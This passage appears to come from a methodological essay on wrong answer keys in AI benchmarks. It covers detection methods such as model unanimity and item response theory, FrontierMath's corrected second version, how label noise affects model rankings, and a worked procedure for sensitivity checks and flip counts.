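The 34 earlier verdicts are the strongest part of this evidence because the experts reached them in 2024, so the twelve models' answers could not have influenced them. However, MMLU-Redux is public and may have been in the models' training data, so the experts' verdicts could have influenced the models' answers.

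Unanimous disagreement with a key is a good sign that the key is wrong, but this rule misses most wrong keys. The 5,406 questions included 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected, and the models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of these. If the rule finds the same 40 percent of errors among questions that MMLU-Redux did not cover, about 40 more wrong keys remain undetected there. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) checked signals based on how models spread their probability over the options against MMLU-Redux. The signals found faulty questions more often than random inspection would, but also missed many.

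The unanimity rule also selects only corrections that cannot change the ranking of the twelve models. Correcting the 61 keys would raise every model's score by the same amount, about 1.1 points. The 51 known errors that the rule missed are more likely to affect the ranking.

### When agreement is weaker evidence

*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) warns that models can also agree on a wrong answer because they share a gap in knowledge or misread a question in the same way. The amount of agreement matters. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) ran 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question. All 37 failed 160 of the questions. The key was correct for most of these, but on seven of them at least 36 models chose the same option, and in six of those seven either the key was wrong or more than one option was right.

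A looser rule gave more mixed results on medical exam questions. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 612 answer keys without seeing any other model's answers. It found a problem with 59 (63 percent) of the 94 questions that all twelve tested models had failed and on which at least eight had chosen the same option.

That review was less one-sided than most, because it included questions on which the models disagreed and 60 randomly chosen questions that all of them had solved. It flagged 125 questions, and removing them raised every model's accuracy by two to three points. The twelve models stayed in the same order, except that two that had been tied ended up 0.3 points apart. However, the reviewer was a language model, and clinicians have not yet checked its judgments.

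### Finding wrong labels from response patterns

A wrong key can also make better models fail a question more often than weaker ones. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this pattern to search 20,986 items from seven benchmarks for wrong keys. Item response theory comes from educational testing and estimates test takers' ability and question difficulty together. *Annotation Error Detection* had already noted that questions tend to have annotation errors when right answers are associated with lower skill.

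Land and Bikel model the chance that a model's answer matches the key as

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The chance of a match therefore starts near c for very weak models and approaches d for very strong ones. On a sound question, d should be close to 1. The search then has four steps:

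1. Record whether each of 114 models matched the key on each item. Drop items on which every language model gave the same answer, since they can't separate strong models from weak ones.
2. Estimate each model's ability, using only items on which generally better models do better.
3. Keep those abilities fixed and fit two curves to each item. One assumes that a perfect model would always match the key (d = 1), and the other that it never would (d = 0).
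4. Subtract the fit of the first curve from the fit of the second. If the result is positive, the key is suspect, and the items with the highest values go to the front of the queue for review.

For example, suppose weak models match the key half the time, as they would by guessing between two options, while the strongest models almost never match it. The curve that falls to zero fits this pattern much better, so the item is flagged. If weak models guess and only the strongest match the key, the item is probably hard rather than mislabeled.

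The method flagged 874 items. Of the 200 most suspicious, 95 percent had a wrong label, excluding items where either answer was acceptable. Counting how many of the ten best models disagreed with the answer key did almost as well, at 91.5 percent. Both figures rely on GPT-5.4, which judged each label after reading other models' arguments for and against it. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed how the items ranked, but the judge could still make the same mistakes as the other models. Land and Bikel also reviewed the most suspicious items by hand.

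The method does not work on items where every model rejects the key, which are the items where Yue and Vance's rule works best, because they show no difference between strong and weak models. Land and Bikel therefore inspected 27 such items separately. They judged 22 to be mislabelled and the other five to be matters of taste.

A flagged item can also have a correct key. This was the case for six items from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions whose keys Land and Bikel assumed to be right. Weaker models seemed to guess on these six, while stronger ones chose the same plausible wrong answer. The response pattern alone isn't enough to tell such an item from one with a wrong key.

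### Labels made by mechanical rules

Many of the wrong labels came from fixed rules for building a benchmark. RM-Bench tests reward models, which score other models' answers during training. Its creators had a model write a good answer and a version with errors added, and produced each in several styles. The label always favours the original. The hard version tests whether reward models prefer style to substance by pairing a very short original with a long, formatted flawed answer.

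Sometimes the short answer is too short to be useful. When a prompt asks for a Tahu Gejrot recipe, the answer labelled as better describes the dish in one sentence, while the answer labelled as worse gives measured ingredients and instructions. The method flagged 32 percent of the hard chat items it could analyse, compared with 13 to 15 percent of the easy and normal ones.

Other errors were copied from older benchmarks. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one question asks how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The key says 150, apparently because its author counted only one apple a day for one of the neighbours. A multiple-choice version kept 150 as the answer and doesn't offer the correct answer, 240, as an option. MMLU-Pro changed the answer to a physics problem from 209.1 metres to 198.7 when converting it to multiple choice, and JudgeBench,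 a later benchmark, copied the wrong key.

Wrong labels can also help identify models that fit a benchmark too closely. On preference tests, the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B matched 78 percent of the suspect labels, compared with 38 percent for its peers. It may have been trained on data that overlaps with the tests, but Land and Bikel could not check because the training data is not public.

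### FrontierMath's second version

FrontierMath comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Problems in Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and those in Tier 4 are research-level. A model can run Python code while it works. It submits its answer as a short program, which the scorer runs. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to some of the problems.

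Early human reviews of FrontierMath had suggested that about 1 problem in 20 needed correcting, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an account of the update by the consultancy Digital Applied. On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before updating any scores.

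Version 2 followed on 12 June and addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page gives the numbers of corrections and removals:

| | Version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) called the errors "small but critical" and reported that all scores were higher and model rankings were similar, but it did not give a rank correlation. Digital Applied lists Tier 4 scores on both versions for only two systems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose from 35.4 to 72.5 percent, and Google's AI co-mathematician rose from 48 to 75.6 percent. Google's system stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from about 13 points to about 3.

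### Can the corrections explain GPT-5.5's rise?

Digital Applied attributes most of GPT-5.5's gain to answers that the model "had right all along". The number of changed problems allows a rough check. Two Tier 4 problems are public and don't count toward the score, which leaves 48 in version 1 and 41 in version 2. GPT-5.5's score of 35.4 percent on version 1 is 17 out of 48. Its score of 72.5 percent on version 2 is 29 out of 40, so one result seems to be missing.

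| GPT-5.5 on Tier 4 | Right | Problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 17 | 48 | 35.4% |
| If all 7 removed problems had counted against it | 17 | 41 | 41.5% |
| If all 12 corrected problems also became right | 29 | 41 | 70.7% |
| Version 2, as reported | 29 | 40 | 72.5% |

The corrections can therefore explain the whole rise only if GPT-5.5 failed all 19 faulty problems in version 1, solved all 12 corrected ones in version 2, and had no net change on the rest. In that case, it solved 17 of the 29 unchanged problems, or 59 percent. At that rate, it would solve about seven of the 12 corrected problems on average, for a total score of about 59 percent, and would solve all 12 only about once in 600 tries.

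The corrected problems may have been easier than the others, since an AI reviewer is more likely to notice an error in a problem it can solve. But new runs probably contributed too. The corrections alone could more easily explain the AI co-mathematician's rise, because it gained only eight right answers, from 23 to 31.

According to systems-analysis.ru, version 2 changed problem statements as well as the procedures for checking answers, so, as with BIRD, it was hard to avoid running the models again. Results on unchanged problems can also vary between runs. *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that when Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro twice on version 1, the model solved six problems each time, but only four of them both times.

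### What the old scores suggested

In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 35 percent on FrontierMath's research-level problems, but 19 of the 48 private problems may have been faulty. If correct answers to those 19 were all marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 60 percent, and GPT-5.5 had solved 17 of the 29 sound problems. The test may therefore have been closer to saturation than the 35 percent score suggested. Two months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88 percent on version 2.

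Comparisons over time can mix the two versions. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* compares Fable 5's 88 percent with a score below 10 percent for Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, in early 2026. If the earlier score was on version 1, it was at most 4 out of 48, and the corrections could have raised it to no more than 16 out of 41, or 39 percent. Most of the improvement would remain, but using the old score could make it look larger than it was.

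The human baseline has the same problem. In *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, Epoch AI estimated it at between 30 and 50 percent, based partly on a competition in which teams attempted a small sample of the uncorrected problems. Some of the teams' correct answers may have been marked wrong, so comparing this range with models' scores on version 2 could overstate the models' lead over humans.

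## Why some label changes reorder systems and others only move scores

Whether a ranking changes depends less on how many labels are wrong than on whether the errors affect the compared systems equally. Models tested on FrontierMath kept a similar order after corrections to about 40 percent of its problems, while several methods changed rank when Sun re-scored their outputs on DocRED.

### Random errors shrink gaps but keep the order

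Suppose each item has two possible labels, such as yes and no, and the gold label is wrong with probability e, whatever the systems output. A system with a true accuracy of a can earn credit in two ways. It can be right where the gold is right, with probability a(1 − e), or it can be wrong where the gold is also wrong, with probability (1 − a)e. Adding these gives:

observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

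The expected gap between two systems is then their true gap multiplied by (1 − 2e). If e is below one half, this factor is positive, so the better system still scores higher on average.

| Error rate of the gold | System with true accuracy of 92% | System with true accuracy of 90% | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.0 | 90.0 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 87.8 | 86.0 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 75.2 | 74.0 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |

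With more answer options, the order of systems survives a higher rate of wrong labels. With four options, and wrong labels spread evenly over the three incorrect ones, the order holds until 75 percent of the labels are wrong. Random errors still shrink the gaps between scores, and smaller gaps are harder to detect. At an error rate of 20 percent, a test with two options needs about 2.8 times as many items to separate the same two systems equally well.

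*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models decide to act, tested the effect of random annotation errors. It scores each model on sensitivity, meaning how well its decisions follow the evidence, and on how much evidence it needs before it acts. The evidence values depend on annotations, so the researchers kept the models' answers fixed and randomly altered 32.7 percent of the annotations by one step, repeating this 300 times. Sensitivity scores fell by 2 to 4 percent, and the model rankings on both scores kept a Spearman correlation above 0.98 with the originals. But the errors also made every model look readier to act, and one model near the midpoint crossed from cautious to slightly eager. Random errors can therefore change a conclusion about one model even when they barely change the ranking.

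### Dorner and Hardt's case for noisy labels

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, studied how to use a fixed number of labels to find the better of two systems on a binary classification task. They proved that, when the total number of labels is large enough, collecting one label per item and using more items is better than the usual practice of collecting several labels per item and taking the majority.

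An example with three labels per item shows why. If each annotator is right 80 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6 percent of the time. The factor (1 − 2e) rises from 0.6 to 0.792, so the expected gap grows by a factor of 1.32. Using the same number of labels to give three times as many items one label each instead reduces the sampling noise by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. A majority of three never enlarges the gap by more than a factor of 1.5, whatever the annotators' accuracy, so labeling more items is always better in this comparison. Dorner and Hardt's proof covers only large budgets, but they also searched more than four billion combinations of settings by computer and found that one label per item consistently did best.

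The theorem requires the labels to be at least as accurate on the items that only the better system gets right as on the items that only the worse system gets right. Label errors don't have to be independent of the systems' errors. Dorner and Hardt argue that labels normally meet this requirement, because items the better system gets wrong tend to be hard for annotators too. For example, if one system fails only the hardest tenth of a test and the other guesses, every item that only the guesser gets right is in that tenth.

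*Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a later work from Hardt's department at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, more broadly describes noisy labels as "not a problem for reliable benchmarking." It supports this with ImageNot, a dataset with the same size and number of classes as ImageNet, the best-known image-recognition benchmark. A program chose ImageNot's images from the web because nearby captions resembled the class names, and people did not curate the labels. Well-known model designs still ranked in exactly the same order on both datasets, with similar relative improvements from one to the next.

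This is impressive evidence, since ImageNot's labels must be far worse than those of most benchmarks. Hardt argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that benchmarks can reliably rank models. Accuracy figures often fail to carry over even between similar datasets, but rankings on ImageNet agree well with rankings on many others. On this view, correcting labels to get a more exact score is mostly wasted effort if the goal is to choose between models.

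However, the researchers trained every design from scratch on ImageNot, so all of them had the same chance to learn the patterns in its labels. Language models are trained on different and often undisclosed data, and Hardt warns in his essay that a worse model may score higher simply because it was better prepared for the test. He proposes training all models on the same task data before comparing them. He also considers benchmarks in general broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

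### How 50 wrong labels can reverse a ranking

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 items with several possible answers each, 50 items have a wrong gold label. System A is truly right on 920 items, including all 50 mislabeled ones. System B is truly right on 900 items but wrong on all 50 mislabeled ones, and on 40 of those its answer matches the wrong gold label.

| Items | Number | A truly right | B truly right | A's credit | B's credit |
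|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct gold label | 950 | 870 | 900 | 870 | 900 |
| Wrong gold label | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 920 | 900 | 870 | 940 |

A should lead by 2 points but trails by 7. If the same number of label errors had been spread at random, they would have marked about 46 of A's correct answers and 45 of B's as wrong. Ignoring the few wrong answers that would happen to match a wrong label, A would have scored about 874 and B about 855, so A would still have led by roughly 2 points.

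The observed gap equals the true gap, minus A's advantage in correct answers on the mislabelled items, plus A's advantage in matching their wrong labels. Here that is 20 − 50 − 40 = −70 items. If the two systems are equal on both counts, the gap stays the same, however many labels are wrong. One wrong label can move the gap by at most two items, so an error rate of 6 percent could hide a lead of up to 12 points, although real systems are unlikely to come near that limit.

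The example violates Dorner and Hardt's condition. B fails only 50 items with correct labels, so at least half of the items that A alone gets right are mislabelled, while every item that B alone gets right has a correct label. Adding more items of the same kind would only make B more certain to rank wrongly above A. Dorner and Hardt point out that majority labels can help when the condition fails, but this works only if most annotators would label each item correctly, which they won't if most of them share the misconception.

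Removing the faulty items would also leave B ahead, by 900 to 870, because A's whole advantage is in the 50 items that the annotators mislabeled.

### Where shared errors come from

Systems most often learn mistakes in the gold labels, such as omitting DISTINCT in text-to-SQL queries, by training on the same annotations. Memorising the test set is a more extreme case, which Dorner and Hardt use to illustrate how their condition can fail.

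The influence can also run the other way, from a system to the gold, as it did when annotators corrected the two parsers' output.

Label errors can also favour a system without either side copying from the other, if the system has a general tendency that happens to match the direction of the errors. For example, the facts missing from DocRED's labels favour cautious methods, even if those methods haven't learned which facts the annotators left out.

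### Northcutt and colleagues' audit of ten test sets

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), the best-known early study of this question, found stable rankings but also reason for caution. It audited ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. A classifier estimated the probability of each possible label for every item, and a program flagged items whose gold label looked wrong. Five crowdworkers then reviewed each flagged item that was checked, seeing both its gold label and the classifier's alternative. They rejected the gold label for 51 percent of these items on average. The confirmed errors implied an average error rate of at least 3.3 percent across the test sets, and about 6 percent for ImageNet.

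Correcting or removing the errors didn't change the order of the 34 models tested on ImageNet or of the 13 tested on CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark. But the order changed drastically on just the images with corrected labels. According to *label errors*, a summary of the study, the large model NASNet fell from first of 34 on these images under the original labels to 29th under the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first.

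Correcting labels can move a smaller model ahead of a larger one. Northcutt and colleagues attribute this to larger models' capacity to learn systematic labelling mistakes from the training data. ImageNet's overall ranking survived because only 1,428 of its 50,000 test images had errors with a clear correction, too few to outweigh the rest. The researchers calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 under corrected labels if the share of such images were 6 percentage points higher.

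That calculation is a useful warning for noisier datasets, but the corrected images may not be typical of all ImageNet's errors. A single classifier chose which labels to question and supplied the alternatives, so the crowdworkers never saw mislabelled images where the classifier's prediction matched the wrong label.

### RePOPE and the models that answer yes

*RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) found a much greater effect on the rankings of image-reading language models. It re-examined POPE, a benchmark that tests whether models can tell if a given object is in a photograph and takes its answers from an existing set of image labels. Two people re-annotated the benchmark's 500 photographs and agreed on each answer. Of the original "yes" labels, 9.3 percent were wrong and another 13.8 percent were ambiguous, compared with only 1.7 percent and 4.3 percent of the "no" labels.

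Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and scored 17 models on both versions. The next table shows some of the models that moved most, with F1 averaged over POPE's three sets of questions.

| Model | "Yes" answers on POPE | F1, POPE | Rank | F1, RePOPE | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1 | 1 | 91.3 | 10 |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9 | 3 | 94.2 | 1 |
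| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8% | 89.7 | 4 | 91.1 | 12 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 52.2% | 89.3 | 7 | 89.8 | 16 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7 | 12 | 94.1 | 2 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4 | 14 | 92.9 | 4 |

Of the 136 pairs of models, 66 reverse order between POPE and RePOPE, so Kendall's tau is only about 0.03, and a model's rank on POPE is almost no help in predicting its rank on RePOPE.

POPE's rankings changed because its wrong "yes" labels outnumbered its wrong "no" labels. A typical mistake was to label a scooter as a motorcycle. A model that says "yes" too readily earns credit for repeating this mistake, while a more careful model loses credit for a correct "no". This bias is the opposite of DocRED's. InternVL2.5-78B was counted as missing 254 objects under the old labels but only 78 under the new ones. InternVL2.5-26B had much less to gain because it started with only 98 misses.

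The top 12 models on POPE also had F1 scores within 1.4 points of each other, so even a modest bias could reorder them. Neuhaus and Hein removed more of the "yes" questions than they corrected, so the new ranking also depends on what they counted as ambiguous.

The new order still has some support, because the five models with the highest F1 on POPE's hardest set of questions under the original labels are also the top five on RePOPE overall. These questions ask about objects that often appear alongside those in the picture, so models that say "yes" too readily score lower on them.

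### ImageNet-Hard's stable ranking

In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (November 2026), Haolin Guo of Meta ran 103 image classifiers on ImageNet-Hard, which contains only images whose label a strong classifier failed to predict in any of 324 zoomed crops. This filter selects mislabeled images as well as hard ones. Guo found that 11.1 percent of ImageNet's own test images were mislabeled, but the share rose to 61 percent among those whose label none of 66 classifiers predicted.

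About half of ImageNet-Hard's images come from ImageNet, for which people had already made new labels. For 32 percent of these images, none of the benchmark's accepted answers was correct. Still, correcting the labels barely changed the classifiers' ranking on a sample of the whole benchmark. The Kendall's tau of 0.90 mentioned earlier (95 percent interval 0.86 to 0.92) means that about 5 percent of classifier pairs changed places. The bad labels seem to have lowered the classifiers' scores by mostly similar amounts.

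Despite a high correlation among all the models, some conclusions about them changed. Effective robustness measures how much better a model does on a difficult test than its accuracy on ordinary images would predict. For 22 models trained to match images with text, the average on ImageNet-Hard rose from −3.7 to +2.1 points after the corrections, so they went from doing worse than expected to doing better. On the half with human corrections, the average rose from −12.5 to −8.4 but stayed negative. Language models made the other corrections, choosing partly from classes that an image-text model had proposed, so the change of sign is less certain than the ranking.

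### Why a one-sided audit cannot lower a score

Many corrections begin with the items on which a model disagrees with the gold label. This finds errors efficiently, because these items are mislabeled much more often than items in a random sample. But correcting only these items can't lower that model's score, because the model was already marked wrong on all of them.

Suppose a system gets R of N items right under the old gold, and reviewers look again only at the N − R items that it got wrong. They leave the labels of its R correct items alone, so it keeps credit for all of them. It has no credit to lose on the others, and gains a point whenever a new label matches its output. If this happens on g items, then:

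new accuracy = (R + g) / N

Since g can't be negative, the score can't fall, however badly the reviewers do their work. If they toss a coin on 100 failed items to choose between the old label and the system's answer, the system will gain credit for about 50 of them. A higher score after such an audit is therefore not evidence that the system was better than reported. The relevant evidence is how often careful reviewers choose the system's answer over the old label, preferably without knowing which is which.

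The proof assumes that the audit removes no items. Removing only items the system got wrong would also raise its accuracy, by shrinking N, but removing some it got right could lower it. The guarantee also covers only the system whose errors the reviewers checked. A rival loses a point if it matched an old label that the reviewers replace. It can also gain a point that the audited system doesn't, if the new label matches only the rival's answer.

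### Accepting extra answers and replacing labels

ImageNet-Hard shows how large the resulting bias can be. Guo scored its ImageNet half in two ways. Lenient scoring accepted the correct classes as well as the old label, so no model could lose credit, just as in a one-sided audit. This raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5 to 70.5 percent.

Strict scoring accepted only classes that people had found in the image. On images that contained any of ImageNet's classes, the same model's accuracy rose from 64.3 to 65.3 percent, but the interval for this gain (−0.2 to 2.2 points) includes zero. The model gained credit for 26 percent of its original errors, which added about 9 points, and lost credit for 13 percent of its original successes, which removed about 8. In those successes, the model's answer had matched an incorrect label for an object that was not in the picture.

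An audit of this model's errors would have found the 9 points but not the 8. The ranking was stable under strict scoring too. Kendall's tau was 0.93, and no top-ten model moved more than two places. On this benchmark, the choice between adding answers and replacing them affected the models' scores much more than it affected which model ranked first.

How reviewers see the answers can add to the bias. *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (2021) stresses that verifying a system's answer is a very different task from labelling the item independently. If an image has two defensible labels, a reviewer may accept either when a system proposes it, but would have to choose one when labelling from scratch. Verification is fairer to systems whose answers are reasonable but differ from the gold label, though it makes comparisons between systems less fair if reviewers see only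 one system's answers.

### Are language models better than their scores?

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025) used a group of language models to flag suspect labels in four datasets for checking whether a text is factually consistent with its source. They also examined a dataset of summary ratings and compared labels from experts, crowdworkers and models. They found many label errors, and correcting them significantly raised the models' measured performance. They concluded that many of the models' supposed mistakes were mistakes in the labels.

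That conclusion is plausible, and a label that experts find to be wrong is wrong no matter who flagged it. But the rise in scores adds little evidence beyond the experts' verdicts, because models that agree with the group that flagged the labels could hardly have lost points. The net effect on the models' true accuracy could be smaller than the reported gain, as it was for the best model on ImageNet-Hard.

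Scoring models from outside the group, as Philippov and colleagues did for lexEN, helps only partly, because it can't rule out errors that language models share.

### What a random sample of agreed items adds

The missing information is how often the system and the gold label give the same wrong answer. Reviewers can estimate this by checking a random sample of the items where the two match.

Suppose a system matches the gold labels on 900 of 1,000 items. Reviewers check all 100 disagreements and find that the system was right on 40, so auditing only the disagreements would raise its accuracy from 90 to 94 percent. They then check 100 random items from the 900 agreements and find 3 where both the label and the system were wrong. That suggests about 27 such items among the 900, which would lower the estimate to 91.3 percent.

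This estimate is rough because the sample is small. With 3 errors in 100 items, the 95 percent interval for the error rate runs from about 0.6 to 8.5 percent, which puts the system's true accuracy between 86.3 and 93.4 percent. That accuracy could be no better than the original 90 percent, or even lower. Even if the sample contained no errors, shared errors could still affect up to about 3 percent of the agreed items. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 items without an error.

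It helps to mix the agreed items with the disputed ones and hide which are which. Reviewers may be quicker to change a label if they know a model's answer differs from it, and may not look closely at an item if they know it is undisputed.

Language models are a poor substitute for people at this stage because they may share the errors the sample is meant to reveal. Guo had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, check labels in ImageNet-A, another set of difficult photographs. A person who labelled some of the same images without seeing any model's answer found 14 wrong labels among the 140 images that could be decided. The two models jointly caught only one of the 14.

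## How to check whether a conclusion survives a change of labels

A sensitivity check repeats an analysis under other defensible labels to see whether its conclusion holds. Most of the work is re-scoring stored outputs.

The steps are easiest to follow on an invented benchmark of 1,000 short event notices. Systems must give the date of each event, and the scorer uses exact match. On the original gold annotations, system A gets 850 items right, B gets 840 and C gets 800.

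### Fix the claim and the versions before scoring

A claim can be about a score (A is 85 percent accurate), a gap (A leads B by one point) or an order (A beats B, and both beat C). New labels may well change the scores without changing the order, so it matters which kind of claim a paper's conclusion depends on. The example tests the order.

The next step is to list the annotation versions. A version is defensible if a competent person could choose it without knowing which system it favours. The example has three versions: the original gold labels, the same labels after a cleaning script, and a re-annotation by an expert who saw no system's output and accepts any way of writing the right date.

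Comparing results across label sets is a stronger test when the sets were made independently than when one was derived from the other. lexEN kept most of its labels from the 2022 revision, so checking that a result holds under both is a fairly weak test. ImageNet has two separate human relabelings. In one, annotators drew a box around every noticeable object, and in the other, raters accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed. *Hard or Mislabeled?* found that for 86 percent of images, the two agree on whether the original label is right. The share of wrong labels is 11.1 percent under one and 15.7 percent under the other, and the paper gives its main results under both.

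### The version table

Re-scoring the stored outputs gives one row per version:

| Gold | A | B | C | A's lead over B | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 850 | 840 | 800 | 10 | A, B, C |
| Cleaned by script | 864 | 868 | 813 | −4 | B, A, C |
| Re-annotated by expert | 879 | 881 | 826 | −2 | B, A, C |

C is at least 40 items behind in every row. The order of A and B depends on the version, with B ahead in two of the three. It is too early to conclude from this that B is better, because one of the rows has a flaw that can't be seen from the scores alone.

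### Removing one rule at a time

A cleaning script should log every label it changes, with the old label, the new label and the rule responsible. The log can then be joined to the outputs to find out which systems gained. The example's script has three rules, which change 35 labels between them:

| Rule | Labels changed | A | B | C | A's lead without this rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling: "Febuary" becomes "February" | 12 | +10 | +9 | +9 | −5 |
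| Format: "2026-05-03" becomes "3 May 2026" | 8 | −7 | +7 | −6 | 10 |
| Year: a date before the notice's publication moves to the next year | 15 | +11 | +12 | +10 | −3 |

The last column shows the result of re-scoring with only the other two rules. B still leads if either the spelling rule or the year rule is dropped, but A is 10 items ahead again if the format rule is dropped, so eight labels out of 1,000 account for the whole reversal.

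The log shows that the cause is date format. A and C copy a date as the notice prints it, as the annotators did, while B always uses the form "3 May 2026". On these eight items, B fails against the original gold labels and A and C fail against the cleaned ones because of how they format the date, not whether they found the right one.

The remedy is to apply a formatting rule to the gold labels and to every system's outputs before comparing them. A then keeps its seven items and B gains seven, so A scores 871, B 868 and C 819, and A leads by 3. The year rule should change only the gold labels, because it corrects facts rather than formats. Every system in a comparison should be subject to the same rules, unlike in the MultiWOZ results, where each tracker came with its own cleaning.

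The three rules here change different items, so their effects add up. When rules form a chain, like the ones that rewrote times in TripPy's code, removing one can change what the others do. Those rules are worth also testing one at a time, or in all combinations. Three rules have eight combinations and ten rules have 1,024, which is still feasible for a scorer that compares strings.

### The re-scored outputs in AMLworld-Compact

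*AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) includes a small analysis of this kind, although it varies the scoring rules, not the gold labels. The paper tests whether language models can spot money laundering in records of transfers. Among other things, it measures how often a model's written reasoning passes a word-matching check for the right sort of vocabulary even though its answer is wrong.

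In their original check, any reasoning that ended in a verdict of "benign" passed one part automatically. They fixed this and, separately, cut the reasoning to its first 8,000 characters, which was all that their AI judges had read. They also repeated the count without 240 records that lacked a reference label for the type of laundering. The table gives the number of records that passed the word check but failed on the answer.

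| Word check | Text | All 1,000 records | 760 records with full labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | full | 538 (53.8%) | 421 (55.4%) |
| Original | first 8,000 characters | 531 (53.1%) | 417 (54.9%) |
| Loophole closed | full | 533 (53.3%) | 417 (54.9%) |
| Loophole closed | first 8,000 characters | 525 (52.5%) | 412 (54.2%) |

All eight figures are a little over half, so none of the three choices matters much. The percentages describe only this sample, which the researchers had deliberately filled with errors. All eight figures also use the same word lists, so their similarity doesn't establish that the check measures good reasoning. When three people applied the same criteria to 28 other outputs, they barely agreed on whether the reasoning matched a laundering pattern (kappa 0.10).

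### Have people read changed and unchanged labels

A log lists what a script changed, but reviewers still have to check whether the changes were right and what the script missed. In the example, reviewers read all 35 changed labels and find that the year rule was wrong twice, on notices about events that had already happened. They also read 100 of the 965 unchanged labels and find 4 errors, which suggests about 39 errors among all 965, with a 95 percent interval from about 11 to 96.

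The reviewers should not know which labels the script changed or what any system answered. Drawing the second sample at random also avoids the bias of a one-sided audit.

Some benchmarks already publish such an estimate. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) tests whether models understand how a program's running time and memory use grow with its input. Its labels come from software that runs each program on inputs of increasing size, and they agree with human annotation 84 percent of the time for running time and 82 percent for memory. Some of the disagreements may be human mistakes, but a lead of a point or two on such labels is worth checking.

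Checking where models disagree with the gold labels is a poor substitute for reading the labels. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) flagged labels in cybersecurity benchmarks that most of their models disagreed with. An automated verifier that used search results checked 998 of them, confirming 238 as errors and classifying 653 as false alarms. Replacing every flagged label with the models' majority answer would have damaged far more labels than it repaired.

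It also helps to look for missed errors with a different method from the one that produced the labels. *CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for finding problems in a collection of skin photographs, including near-duplicate images. People judged pairs that one image-analysis model had picked out as similar, which could favour detection methods resembling that model. So the researchers searched again with other methods and found 17 more duplicate pairs. Adding these to the gold labels changed the score of SelfClean, one of the detection methods, by no more than 0.1 percent.

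### The flip count

The flip count is the smallest number of label changes that would reverse the order of two systems. Suppose A leads B by k items. The most damaging change takes an item that only A gets right and moves its label from A's answer to B's. A loses one item and B gains one, so the lead shrinks by 2. After m such changes the lead is k − 2m, which is negative as soon as m exceeds k/2. The smallest whole number that does this is

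flip count = floor(k/2) + 1

where floor means rounding down. For 850 against 840, k is 10 and the flip count is 6. Five changes would only produce a tie. There are always enough items for this, because A can't lead by k without being the only one right on at least k items.

The format rule changed seven labels from A's answer to B's, one more than the minimum needed to put B ahead, which turned A's lead of 10 into a deficit of 4.

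A change narrows the gap by only one item if the new label matches neither system or a reviewer deletes the item, because A loses one item and B gains nothing. Reversing the order then takes k + 1 changes, or 11 here. The formula doesn't apply to pooled F1.

### Comparing the flip count with the error rate

Six labels are 0.6 percent of the benchmark, and the reviewers' sample suggested that about 4 percent are wrong. Label errors could therefore explain A's lead over B. If at most five labels could be wrong, no correction could reverse the order.

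B leads C by 40 items on the original gold labels, so the flip count is 21. Perhaps 40 labels are wrong, so even this lead is not guaranteed to survive correction.

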